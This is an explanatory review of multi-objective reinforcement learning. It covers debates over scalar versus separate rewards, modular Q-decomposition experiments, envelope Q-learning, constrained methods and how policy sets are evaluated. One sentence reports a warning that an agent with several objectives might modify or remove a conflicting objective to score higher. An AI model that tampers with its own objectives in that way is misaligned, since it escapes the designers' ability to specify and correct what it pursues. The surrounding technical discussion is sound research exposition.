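Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals show signs of having separate rewards, as we would expect if such rewards are useful. Mammals have innate drives for food, water, sex and social contact, and even a drive for a single nutrient can involve several signals. Salt, for example, activates taste receptors, internal signals that track what the animal has swallowed, and detectors that monitor the concentration of the blood. Because pain calls for an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days, Vamplew and colleagues conclude that no single reward signal could combine the two. This conclusion seems too strong, since discounting lets an agent compare immediate rewards with delayed ones.

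The obvious candidate for a single reward signal in the brain is dopamine. But dopamine corresponds more closely to a *reward prediction error*, the difference between what an animal expected and what it got. In reinforcement learning, the error is

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

where r is the reward and V is the estimated value of a state. Suppose an animal unexpectedly receives juice worth 1. The error is 1, and dopamine rises. If a tone always comes before the juice, the animal learns to expect it. The tone then raises the animal's expectations from 0 to 1 and triggers the dopamine, and when the juice arrives as predicted, the error is 0.

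Vamplew and colleagues argue that even if dopamine alone carries reward prediction errors, an animal may still have many objectives, because dopamine drives learning in many areas, including vision, hearing, smell and taste. Other chemicals, such as oxytocin and serotonin, also contribute to attachment and motivation.

They put more weight on how values change with an animal's needs. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, seems to represent the value of potential rewards. That value is higher for food when an animal is hungry and for drink when it is thirsty. A supporter of scalar rewards can reply that hunger is part of the animal's state, so a single reward could depend on it.

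An experiment with rats, described in *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024), weakens this reply. The rats learned to associate one lever with sugary juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. The experimenters then put them in a state that mimicked the brain chemistry of salt deprivation, which they had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever. An agent that learns one value for each lever from past rewards would keep avoiding the salt lever until it had tasted the salt water again and found it rewarding.

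Millidge and colleagues explain this with a model that learns a separate value for each type of reward and adds the values together, weighted by the animal's current needs:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Suppose the sugar lever has a value of 5 for sugar, the salt lever has a value of 4 for salt, and the weights are normally 1 for sugar and −2 for salt. The sugar lever is then worth 5 and the salt lever −8. If deprivation changes the weight on salt to 2, the salt lever is worth 8, and the rat prefers it without new learning. If the weights never change, the model gives the same values as ordinary learning from one combined reward.

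Millidge and colleagues looked for separate values in the brain by reanalysing recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, which was shown symbols that signalled different amounts of juice or banana. All 19 neurons responded to the reward's overall value, and the responses of 7 also depended on its type, so the recordings contain signs of both separate rewards and a common scale. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is very small. Other researchers have explained the rats' behaviour by proposing that the animals plan with a model of the world, or that they predict which states will follow and then revalue those states.

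Animals also don't seem to prepare fully for needs they don't currently have. In a study that Millidge and colleagues cite, fish that first encountered a stimulus when hungry later chose it much more often than an equally good one they had encountered when full. In another, the dopamine neurons of animals trained when full responded as if the animals had not learned the task. An ideal multi-objective agent would have learned equally well whether hungry or full.

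### Evolution's single criterion

Evolution selects for reproductive success, so one could say all these drives serve a single objective. Silver and colleagues describe reproductive success as one possible reward signal behind natural intelligence. They think it may explain the brain a baby is born with, while learning from an internal reward explains how that brain develops into an adult's.

Vamplew and colleagues answer that although evolution selects for reproduction, an animal doesn't need to represent reproduction as a goal. It seeks food, sex and the company of its young, and reproduces as a result.

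Brennan and colleagues discuss a result about a population in which every member faces the same choice, and only those that choose correctly have offspring. One action is correct in 80% of generations and the other in 20%. An individual has the best chance of having offspring if it always takes the first action, but a population that did so would die out the first time the second was correct. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% take the first action and 20% the second, although each individual then succeeds only 68% of the time. Selection for one criterion can therefore favour individuals that don't maximise their own chances, but it doesn't follow that they must have several drives.

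Silver and colleagues already allow that an agent's internal reward may differ from the goal its designer had in mind, so they can accept much of this. The remaining dispute is whether that internal reward is a single number. Some neuroscientists think the brain converts different rewards into a common currency when it makes a choice. Vamplew and colleagues accept that it might, but reply that the exchange rate changes with the animal's needs. Their own agents also combine their rewards into one number when they choose. The biological evidence is therefore a better argument against fixed weights than against a common currency, and engineers don't have to copy the brain in either respect.

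### Internal objectives and other concessions

Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent trained on one reward might develop internal rewards, and they explain why these could be useful. An animal that can taste nutrients gets a signal that it has eaten something good, long before the food improves its health. Similarly, a team of rovers searching another planet for life would learn very little from one reward at the end of the mission. They would learn faster from intermediate rewards for activities that tend to lead to success.

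They would prefer designers to provide such rewards, but they acknowledge that this is a practical preference and not an argument against the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which is theoretical. If designers let the agent form its own objectives, they may also find it harder to know what those objectives are.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley concede that learning from several rewards generally takes more computing power, and that the amount rises with the number of objectives. They expect this to be partly offset when preferences change often, because the agent can reuse its experience. They also report that there was little research on multi-objective reinforcement learning before about 2013, and that it still made up less than 1% of work on reinforcement learning when they wrote. As a result, its algorithms were less refined than single-reward ones, especially for large neural networks.

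Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with several objectives might have an incentive to modify or remove one that conflicts badly with another, so that it can score higher overall.

### More than several channels?

A reader of Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley's post on an AI safety forum asked what multi-objective learning offered beyond the obvious consequences of splitting the reward into several channels. The reply repeated the arguments about specification, trade-offs and changing values, and added that designers could encode several ethical systems as separate objectives and have the agent look for a compromise when those systems disagree. This is a possible use of separate channels, but it doesn't show that multi-objective learning offers anything more.

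A commenter on Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's post asked why an agent that calculates a vector of values and then applies a function to get one number shouldn't be called ordinary reinforcement learning with a complicated objective. The commenter then named two benefits that a single objective could not provide, which are that people can inspect the vector and that they can change the function while the agent is running. One of the post's authors replied that the label was a matter of semantics, but that their agents combined the values when choosing an action. The commenter's description would have been fair if the agents had combined the rewards before learning.

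## The case for separate learners that compete over each action

A third group of researchers gives each objective its own learner, called a *module*. Each module learns from its own reward how good every action would be for its objective. To choose an action, the agent adds up the modules' estimates and takes the action with the highest total. The agent settles conflicts between objectives when it acts, whereas in the standard design someone settles them earlier, when combining the rewards.

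Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) at Princeton University ran the best-known experiments on this idea, reported in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. They point out that an agent with several needs has only one body, so it must resolve conflicts between those needs before it moves. They argue that waiting until just before the agent moves to resolve them helps it learn.

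### Adding up action values

Each module estimates *action values*. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Each module counts only its own reward in that return.

Suppose a delivery robot has one module for deliveries and one for keeping its battery charged. At a junction, the left turn leads to a customer, the right turn leads to a charger, and the road ahead leads to a more distant customer near another charger.

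| Action | Delivery module | Battery module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Right | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Straight on | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The robot goes straight on, although neither module gives that action its highest value. If each module had reported only its top action, left and right would have tied. For this reason, the modules in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) report values rather than recommendations. The robot's choice can also change without new learning. If the battery runs low, the battery module's values might change to 3, 14 and 8, and the robot would turn right.

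Adding the modules' values is a linear weighting with equal weights, so an agent that does this would never select route C, the compromise among the three delivery routes. A designer who wants the agent to put its most neglected objective first has to build that into the modules' rewards, as Dulberg and colleagues did.

### Four needs in a grid world

Their agent moves around a grid with four resources, which are concentrated around the corners of a square 10 steps wide. It has four internal variables, like an animal's water or sugar levels, and each rises when the agent steps onto a cell containing the matching resource. All four start at 0.5 and have a set point of 5. Each falls by 0.004 per step, or one unit every 250 steps. The resources never run out, but an agent that stays in one corner will satisfy one need while the other three grow.

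The agent can move in four directions and sees its internal variables and the resources in the 3 × 3 block of cells around it. Each run is a single episode of 30,000 steps, so the agent has to learn while its variables are falling.

Dulberg and colleagues compared two designs. One was a standard deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values, with a single reward for all four needs. The other had four smaller networks, one for each need, and acted on the sum of their values. Each design had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total, and every network received the same inputs.

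The first experiment varied how much the agents explored. Both designs took a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest value otherwise. Dulberg and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 over periods ranging from a single step to 10,000 steps, then measured how far the variables were from their set points in the second half of the run. The single network did better the longer it explored. The modular agent did about equally well at every setting, and with almost no random exploration it matched or beat the best single networks.

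In the second experiment, ε fell over 5,000 steps. The single network overshot the set points and took longer than the modular agent to reach stable levels. From step 15,000, Dulberg and colleagues held one variable at 20, a value that neither agent had met before. The modular agent kept the other three variables near their set points, but the single network lost control of them and showed no clear recovery. These results are averages over 50 trained agents of each kind.

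The 2022 paper predicted that the advantages would grow with the number of needs. The same researchers tested this in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), which reports simulations in a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without outside prompting and coped better when the environment changed. They also kept their variables in balance as the number of competing needs increased.

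Dulberg and colleagues hypothesised in 2022 that exploitation by one module serves as exploration for another. When the water module dominates, it takes the agent to the water, and the food module learns what is there even though it would never have sent the agent there. Later the need for food grows, the food module dominates, and the water module learns about somewhere new. Changing needs can't be the whole explanation, because the single network also received all four levels and a reward that depended on them. The distinctive claim is that disagreements between modules move the agent around. The analysis in the 2023 article supports the hypothesis, and also indicates that the modular design represents the problem more efficiently.

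### What the comparison isolates

The modular agent in the 2022 experiment differed from the other design in having separate networks and separate rewards, which were calculated with a different formula.

Let d₁ to d₄ be the distances of the four variables from their set points. The single network's reward at each step was the fall in

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

Each module's reward was the fall in the same expression calculated from its own variable alone, which simplifies to d². The four module rewards therefore don't add up to the single network's reward. Suppose one variable is 4 units from its set point, another is 1 unit away and the rest are on target. Moving the first variable 1 unit closer gives a reward of about 7 under either formula. Moving the second to its set point gives its module a reward of 1 but gives the single network only 0.03, because the larger deviation dominates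 the square root. The modular agent therefore had a much stronger incentive to deal with small needs while a large one remained.

This matters most for the clamping experiment. A variable fixed at 20 is 15 units from its set point and adds 50,625 to the sum under the root. Suppose another variable then moves from 2 units away to 1, with the remaining two on target. Before the clamp, the single network would have received a reward of 3 for this change. After it, the reward is about 0.03, roughly 90 times less, while the module responsible for that variable still receives 3. Dulberg and colleagues note that the clamped variable can't produce any reward, but under their formula it also removes most of the single network's reward for regulating the others. The single network's failure to recover may therefore be due more to this formula than to the merits of separate learners. A cleaner test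 would have given the single network the sum of the four modules' rewards.

An earlier experiment does separate the effect of the rewards from that of the network. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) placed five fruits at random among ten possible locations on a 10 × 10 grid, with a reward of 1 for each fruit eaten. They trained the same network in two ways. One version learned from errors in its estimate of the total reward, as a deep Q-network does. The other had a separate reward for each of the ten locations and learned from the error in its estimate for each one.

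The version with separate rewards did clearly better. Both versions learned from random moves, so better exploration can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the value of one fruit depends on little more than the agent's position and whether the fruit is still there, while the total value depends on every fruit. When the researchers rewired the network so that each part received only information about its own fruit, the version with separate rewards improved further and the single-reward version got worse.

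So separate rewards can speed up learning even when the network is the same. Specialised networks may also help. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, agents whose networks had less specialised parts kept less accurate internal estimates and performed worse than a fully modular agent in a navigation task. The Princeton agent could have benefited from both effects, and the 2022 results don't show how much each contributed.

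### Why independent modules overestimate

Russell and Zimdars had identified a more basic problem with independent modules almost twenty years earlier. In standard Q-learning, a module updates its estimate towards

rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′)

where rᵢ is the module's own reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available there. The module thus assumes that its own favourite action will come next, and again at every later step. In fact the whole agent chooses by the total, and often picks something else. Every module can make this mistake at once, so the sum of their values can describe a future in which they all get what they want.

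*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows how this can fail, using an agent that can pursue either of two goals or stay put. Suppose the delivery robot has time to serve only one of two customers, who live in opposite directions. Each customer is worth 10 and has a separate module. Going north is worth 10 to the first module and 0 to the second, for a total of 10. Going south also totals 10. If γ is 0.9, waiting one step is worth 9 to each module, because each calculates as if the robot will serve its own customer next. Waiting therefore totals 18, so the robot waits. It faces the same choice at every step and never moves.

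With rewards r₁ and r₂, this happens whenever γ is greater than both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂). If the two rewards are equal, the threshold is 0.5.

Russell and Zimdars's remedy is to have each module learn from the action that the whole agent actually takes next. The update becomes

rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

where a′ is now the agent's next action, whichever module favoured it. This learning rule is called Sarsa. If the robot would go north after waiting, then waiting is worth 9 to the first module and 0 to the second. The total is 9, which is less than 10, so the robot sets off at once. Russell and Zimdars found that the agent as a whole reaches the best policy when its modules learn in this way, and that it falls short when they use ordinary Q-learning.

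Sarsa has the drawback that its values include the effects of the random actions an agent takes to explore. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues avoid this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* by finding the action with the highest total value, then updating every module towards its own value for that action. They proved that when the agent stores its values in a table, this method converges to the best policy for the summed reward and to the correct value for each module.

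They also compared it with independent modules in two simulations. In a small grid world, collecting a treasure worth 15 ended the episode, and gold worth 10 lay among some cliffs. With independent modules, the agent stopped directly below the treasure and pushed against a wall until the episode ended. The treasure module gave staying nearly the same value as moving up, since the agent could always collect the treasure later, while the gold module favoured staying because its value estimate assumed the agent could still reach the gold. In a lunar lander simulation, the agent with independent modules tended to crash, because crashing quickly meant fewer penalties for fuel, speed and instability, and the modules for those penalties outweighed the others. Agents whose modules learned from the joint choice of action solved both tasks.

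The Princeton experiments trained every module with the standard deep Q-network method, so their modules were of the independent kind. Two features of the task probably kept the problem small. Visiting one corner only postpones a visit to the others, so the agent doesn't have to give up one goal for another. The discount factor was 0.5, which reduces a reward ten steps later to about a thousandth of its value, so the modules had little future reward to overestimate. Dulberg and colleagues chose that value because the single network did best with it. The waiting problem gets worse as the discount factor rises, so it is uncertain whether their modular agent would do as well on a task that needs more foresight.

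The remedy also changes what a modular agent is. When all the modules evaluate the same policy, their values add up exactly to the value of the summed reward, as *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) sets out:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

A corrected modular agent therefore has the same optimal policy as an agent trained on the weighted sum as a single reward. Settling the conflict between modules at each action may still make that policy easier to learn.

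It also makes the modules less independent. An independent battery module learns the best way to keep the battery charged, which doesn't depend on the robot's other priorities. Once corrected, the module instead learns how well the battery will do under the robot's current compromise, and has to learn again if the compromise changes. The robustness that Dulberg and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on the independence that causes modules to overestimate.

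### Ms. Pac-Man

The largest early success for separate learners was in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Van Seijen and colleagues at Microsoft Maluuba gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward function. Their Hybrid Reward Architecture scored 25,304 points from the game's normal start, compared with 15,693 for humans and 6,673 for the best earlier learning program. It scored 23,770 from random points in games played by people, compared with 15,375 for humans and 2,251 for the best earlier program.

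The program avoided the overestimation problem differently, by valuing each location as if all later moves were random. The separate values then add up to the correct value of random play, so the resulting policy isn't generally the best one. Van Seijen and colleagues accepted this because the values were easy to learn and worked well for navigating a maze.

The program also had a lot of help. Its designers extracted the position of every object from the screen and split the game into nearly 1,800 small prediction problems, each simple enough to solve with a table. The object positions alone don't explain the scores, since a standard single-reward method called A3C managed only 2,423 and 589 points with similar information. But the result reflects the designers' knowledge of the game as well as the separate rewards. (A later version reached the maximum score of 999,990 by recording and replaying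 sequences of moves that had completed a level, which says little about the value of separate learners.)

Without added exploration, the program did very poorly, repeating the same bad route. Hundreds of competing learners did not produce enough exploration by themselves, so having many modules doesn't guarantee the benefit seen in the Princeton grid world. There, the agent's needs kept growing, which penalised it for staying in one place.

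The other problem was the scale of the values. The program improved to about 10,000 points and then got worse, because touching a ghost was worth −1,000 and an ordinary pellet only 10. When few pellets were left, the ghost penalty outweighed them and the program couldn't finish the level. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the values for scoring points to between 0 and 1 and cutting the ghost weight to −10. They had to choose the trade-off by hand, as the designer of a single reward does, but at a later stage.

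### Later work

Researchers who study homeostatic agents have cited the Princeton result but have not repeated the experiment. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) discusses it but uses a single agent, and the review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the results suggest a gain in efficiency in complex environments.

*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) offers some evidence of similar robustness in groups of robots. When the researchers swapped a reward designed to align each robot with the swarm for a purely self-interested one, robots with a modular representation performed as well as before, while those using a more conventional learning method did much worse. The researchers can't yet explain this, and a modular representation need not involve a separate reward for each module, so the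 result supports the Princeton findings only loosely.

Q-decomposition is still used. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines it with a method that passes rewards back faster to the actions that caused them. Each component of the reward has its own learner, and all the learners evaluate the whole agent's policy, as Russell and Zimdars recommended.

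*Strategy Masking* (2025) uses separate values to give people more control. Each value tracks the expected benefit of a particular kind of behaviour, and a user can hide some values from the agent when it makes a decision. If a delivery robot had a separate value for the time it saves by cutting across gardens, its owner could remove that incentive without retraining the robot. This only works for behaviour that somebody thought to track separately. And if the values come from modules that learned under a shared policy, the remaining values will still be based on a robot that cuts across gardens until it has learned from its new behaviour.

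## How an agent learns from several rewards

Most multi-objective methods use one learner that estimates the return on every objective. Some methods need the utility function before training starts, while others don't need it until someone uses the agent. Methods also differ in which utility functions they can handle.

### One weighting at a time

The simplest method turns the problem back into ordinary reinforcement learning. The designer picks a weight for each objective, and the agent learns action values for the weighted sum of its rewards:

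Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[w·r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here w is the list of weights, r is the vector reward and w·r is the weighted sum. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Once the agent has learned a policy, the designer records its return on each objective, changes the weights and trains again. After many rounds, the designer keeps every policy that is best for at least one weighting. The returns of these policies form the *convex coverage set*. For the delivery robot, the set contains route A at (10, 0) and route B at (0, 10), but not the compromise C at (4, 4).

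Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, call repeated training the most common strategy for finding a set of policies. Optimistic linear support avoids some of the training runs by working out at which weights a new policy could help most. If speed has weight w, route A is worth 10w and route B is worth 10(1 − w). Both are worth 5 at w = 0.5, so the designer trains there next. The best remaining route, C, is worth only 4 there, so the search can stop. With more objectives, the designer has to find where many planes intersect, which Yang and colleagues found intractable above three objectives.

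Repeated training also wastes experience. A robot that has learned to drive around the town with a weight of 0.7 on speed has to learn again with a weight of 0.6, even though it will probably drive in much the same way.

### One network for every weighting

A preference-conditioned policy takes the reward weights as an input, so one network can learn from all the agent's experience. Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a policy by relabelling. Whenever the agent took a step, they stored copies of that step with different random weights and recalculated the reward for each copy. Their agent moved a particle along a line towards a target, trading travel time against fuel. As the weight on time rose, the particle arrived sooner and generally burned more fuel. Its behaviour was close to the best possible,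 but it accelerated gently where it should have accelerated hard and then coasted. Two extra copies per step worked best in this task. With too many, the agent learns mostly from actions it chose under other weights.

Envelope Q-learning, which Yang, Sun and Narasimhan introduced, gets more out of this shared experience. The network takes a state and a weighting, and gives a vector of values for each action, Q(s, a, w). An earlier method, scalarised Q-learning, moves the vector towards

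r + γQ(s′, a*, w)

where a* is the action that maximises w·Q(s′, a′, w). Envelope Q-learning searches over weightings as well as actions. Its target is

r + γQ(s′, a*, w*)

where a* and w* are the action and weighting that maximise w·Q(s′, a′, w′). The user's weights, w, still score every candidate. The other weightings, w′, only supply more candidates to score.

Suppose that early in training the network matches its two best routes to the wrong preferences. For weights of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on safety, it outputs the footpath's values, (0, 10). For the reverse weights, it outputs the main road's, (10, 0). Scalarised Q-learning considers only the values under the current weights, so for the user who prefers speed it gets (0, 10), which is worth 3. Envelope Q-learning also considers the values under the other weights, so it selects (10, 0), which is worth 7 to this user. It can do this because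 a route earns the same scores whichever preference led the agent to try it.

Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The agent draws a random weighting for the episode, acts on it with some exploration, and stores each step with its vector reward.
2. It draws a batch of stored steps and a batch of weightings, and calculates a target for every pair. It searches for w* only within the batch, because it can't search every possible weighting.
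3. It adjusts the network to reduce two errors, which are the squared distance between the predicted and target vectors and the gap between their weighted totals.

Training starts with the first error and gradually shifts to the second. Minimising the first keeps the predictions close to returns the agent could get, but it is hard to do by itself because the best policy jumps between many separate solutions as the weights change. Yang and colleagues proved that repeating the exact update leads to values that are optimal for every weighting. The proof doesn't extend to a neural network that only approximates the update.

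The two methods were compared on four tasks, using coverage and utility as measures. Coverage is how well the agent recovers the convex coverage set, with a maximum of 1, and utility is an average over random preferences.

| Task | Objectives | Measure | Scalarised | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine collecting treasure | 2 | Coverage | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Tree of fruits with different nutrients | 6 | Coverage | 0.914 | 0.987 |
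| Restaurant-booking dialogue | 2 | Utility | 2.38 | 2.65 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 5 | Utility | 162.7 | 321.2 |

The difference in Mario is large, but the five runs also varied widely, with standard deviations of 78 and 147. Yang and colleagues also built the first two tasks so that each of the best outcomes is optimal under some linear weighting, so neither task includes anything like route C, which no linear method can find.

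The trained agent could also infer a hidden preference from scalar rewards. In the fruit tree task, it put most of the weight on the right nutrient after 15 episodes. It did less well in Mario, where the right objective had the highest weight after 100 episodes in only three of five versions of the game.

Later researchers have applied the same idea to robots, whose actions vary continuously. *PD-MORL*, for example, uses a single network for continuous robotic control (*PD-MORL*, 2022). Others have adapted proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. In the version that de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe, the network estimates this advantage separately for each objective. The policy then learns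 by increasing

log π(a | s, w) × (w·advantage)

where π(a | s, w) is the probability of the action given the state and the weights. If an action is 4 better than expected on speed and 2 worse on safety, its weighted advantage is 2.2 at weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so the agent takes it more often. At the reverse weights the advantage is −0.2, and the agent takes it slightly less often.

### Asking for a balance of results

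A weighted sum can hide a conflict between objectives. Each objective has a *gradient*, the direction in which to change the network's parameters to improve that objective fastest. Suppose a network has two parameters and the gradients are (4, 1) for speed and (−2, 1) for safety. Their average is (1, 1). A small step in that direction improves speed at a rate of 5 but worsens safety at a rate of 1.

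*Preference-controllable reinforcement learning* (PCRL) handles conflicts between objectives with methods from multi-objective optimisation. *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train one policy that takes the user's preference as input and aims for the matching region of the Pareto front. The agent calculates a gradient for each objective, and an optimiser combines the gradients into one policy update.

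The framework works with several optimisers, including exact Pareto optimal search (EPO). According to *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), EPO looks for a Pareto-optimal solution whose scores line up exactly with the preference vector. Yang, Zhou and colleagues also designed their own optimiser, which adds a term for matching the preference, and analysed its convergence. They tested PCRL against leading multi-objective methods in environments with up to six objectives. Their optimiser followed preferences significantly better than existing methods and found more diverse solutions with higher utility.

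All four of these researchers also worked on a related method, which He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, designed mainly for language models. It combines two aims, which are to maximise the weighted sum of the objectives and to keep the rewards close to the preference vector. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two aims, the method chooses a number c between 0 and 1 that minimises

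‖c g₁ + (1 − c) g₂‖²

which is the squared length of the combined step. If the minimum is above zero, the step improves both aims. With the gradients (4, 1) and (−2, 1), the best c is one third and the step is (0, 1), which improves both at a rate of 1. If the minimum is zero, no small step can improve both.

He and colleagues illustrated the method with a simulated fisherman who can catch fish or gather wood. They first trained nine ordinary PPO agents, with weights on wood from 0.1 to 0.9. Most of these agents pursued one resource almost exclusively. The single agent trained with the new method produced mixtures of fish and wood close to the ones requested, and its results lay on the Pareto front.

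The two methods use preference weights differently. Suppose a courier firm looks at average results and chooses weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for safety. If the weights are an exchange rate, the robot should always take A, which is worth 6. If they describe the balance of results the firm wants, it should take A on 60% of deliveries and B on 40%, for averages of (6, 4). That mixture is worth only 5.2 at the exchange rate. The fisherman who collected only wood may therefore have acted optimally under the linear weights. An agent that matches proportions is easier to set to an intermediate balance, but it can serve a user badly if the user meant the weights as an exchange rate.

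*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a competing method, criticises PCRL for repairing conflicts after they arise while still aiming for the largest weighted sum. This seems less true when PCRL uses EPO, which aims to match a preference vector instead. The paper also criticises the extra computation PCRL needs, since each update has to solve a small optimisation problem over the gradients.

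### Utilities that depend on running totals

With a non-linear utility function, the right action can depend on the rewards received so far. Suppose the robot makes two deliveries a day and its utility is the lower of its two reward totals. In the morning, roadworks force it to take route A or route B, with equal probability, but in the afternoon it can choose any route.

| Afternoon route | Utility after A | Utility after B | Average |
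|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Always B | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The opposite of the morning's route | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the state includes only the robot's location and the time of day, the robot can't tell which kind of morning it has had, so its best possible average is 5. Adding the rewards received so far to the state raises this to 10.

Let c be the vector of totals before an action. For an episode without discounting, the agent updates Q(s, c, a) towards

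- u(c + r), if the episode ends with this action
- max Q(s′, c + r, a′), if it continues

where u is the utility function. After a morning on A, c is (10, 0). Taking B then gives u(10, 10) = 10, while taking C gives u(14, 4) = 4. The afternoon value then feeds back into the morning's decision in the usual way. The agent can use ordinary Q-learning again because the larger state contains everything the utility depends on.

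This update maximises the average utility of individual episodes (ESR). Under SER, the agent has to compare whole policies instead. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) includes an algorithm that does this. The agent starts with a list of possible policies and learns a value vector for each. At the start of an episode, it uses the utility function to pick a policy, and then follows that policy to the end. For policy p, it updates the values using the vector error

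δ = r + γQ(s′, p) − Q(s, p)

The agent commits to one policy because reconsidering the trade-off at every decision could leave it with a combination of rewards that nobody would have chosen. However, it can only choose from the policies on its list.

*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) combines a preference-conditioned policy with smooth Tchebycheff, a non-linear utility that depends mainly on the objective with the largest weighted shortfall from a target. Suppose the target is (10, 10), the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the utility is applied to average results. Without smoothing, the best mixture of A and B averages (6, 4), because both weighted shortfalls are then equal, at 2.4. Under a linear weighting, the robot would switch abruptly from always taking B to always taking A as the weight on speed passed 0.5.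 For problems small enough to store in tables, Kubo and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, each preference in their setting has a single best return vector, and that a small change in preference produces only a limited change in returns.

### Strict priorities and minimum standards

Some users would rather rank the objectives than weight them. For a strict order, the agent first keeps only the actions with the highest value on the most important objective, then uses the next objective to choose among them. In practice, learned values are almost never exactly equal, so the first objective would decide nearly everything. Designers can allow some slack:

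Keep action a if Q₁(s, a) ≥ max Q₁(s, a′) − slack

If safety comes first and the slack is 5, only B remains, because C's safety score is 6 below B's. If the slack is 6, B and C both remain, and the robot picks C because C is faster. An ordered rule can therefore select a compromise that no linear weighting would choose, though choosing the size of the slack is still a decision about the trade-off.

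A *constrained* agent maximises one objective while keeping another above a floor. The usual approach gives the constraint a price, called a multiplier and written λ. The agent learns from the reward

r_speed + λ r_safety

and after each round of training, it updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(floor − average safety return))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The weight on safety increases when the agent falls short of the floor and decreases when the agent exceeds it. The designer can therefore set a floor without knowing what weight would achieve it.

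With a floor of 3 and η at 0.1, the robot starts on A, the fastest route. Its safety return is 0, so λ rises by 0.3 after each round. Once λ passes 1, B is worth more than A, and the robot switches. Its safety return is now 10, which lowers λ by 0.7, and the robot soon switches back. Over many rounds, it takes A about 70% of the time and B about 30%, for average scores of (7, 3). The average safety score meets the floor exactly, but each round scores either 0 or 10, when the firm asked for at least 3. The robot never takes C, which has a safety score of 4 every time, because for any given λ it is still maximising a weighted sum.

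*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) reports that multiplier and penalty methods often oscillate in this way or enforce their constraints weakly. A mixture of A and B meets a minimum set for the average, but ensuring that every delivery meets it requires a constraint on each episode.

One policy can also combine adjustable weights with a fixed requirement. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) describes a controller trained for a heavy-duty hybrid powertrain. The controller balances six objectives and must end each drive with the battery's charge within a set range. In a representative run, it met this requirement on six driving cycles at all 32 preference settings tested. Over ten runs, it met the requirement more often than a comparison method that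 used a value network.

Rownak and colleagues' method compares simulated drives within a group and rescales their scores to have a similar spread. They proved that the order of the calculations matters. Weighting the objectives first and then rescaling the total preserves the user's preference, but rescaling each objective separately first changes it. Suppose the weights are equal, but speed scores have a spread of 10 and safety scores a spread of 1. Dividing each by its own spread makes a point of speed count for only a tenth as much as a point of safety. The spreads also change with the policy, so the user's weights change in meaning during training.

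### Scoring a set of policies

When the preference is unknown, researchers must score a whole set of policies. The most common measure is *hypervolume*. With two objectives, each policy's scores mark one corner of a rectangle, and a reference point representing a poor outcome marks the opposite corner. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting any overlap once.

With a reference point of (−1, −1), A covers an area of 11 × 1 and B covers 1 × 11. They overlap in one unit, so together they cover 21 units. C covers 5 × 5, or 25 units, but A and B already cover 9 of those. Adding C raises the total by 16, to 37.

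The reference point affects how important C's contribution looks. C adds 76% to the hypervolume here, but with a reference point of (−10, −10), A and B already cover 300, so C's 16 units add only 5%. Rescaling an objective can also change the comparison.

*Expected utility* is closer to measuring what users want. Researchers draw many possible preferences, find the best policy in the set for each, and average the resulting utilities. If every linear weighting is equally likely, A and B have an expected utility of 7.5. Adding C raises the hypervolume but not this expected utility, because C is never the best choice under a linear weighting. Hypervolume is the better guide in this case for users who care about the worse of the two scores.

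Neither hypervolume nor expected utility measures steerability. If someone wires the robot's dial backwards, the robot takes B when asked for speed and A when asked for safety. Its set of results is the same, so its hypervolume doesn't change. Its expected utility doesn't change either, because the calculation assumes that each user gets the best policy in the set.

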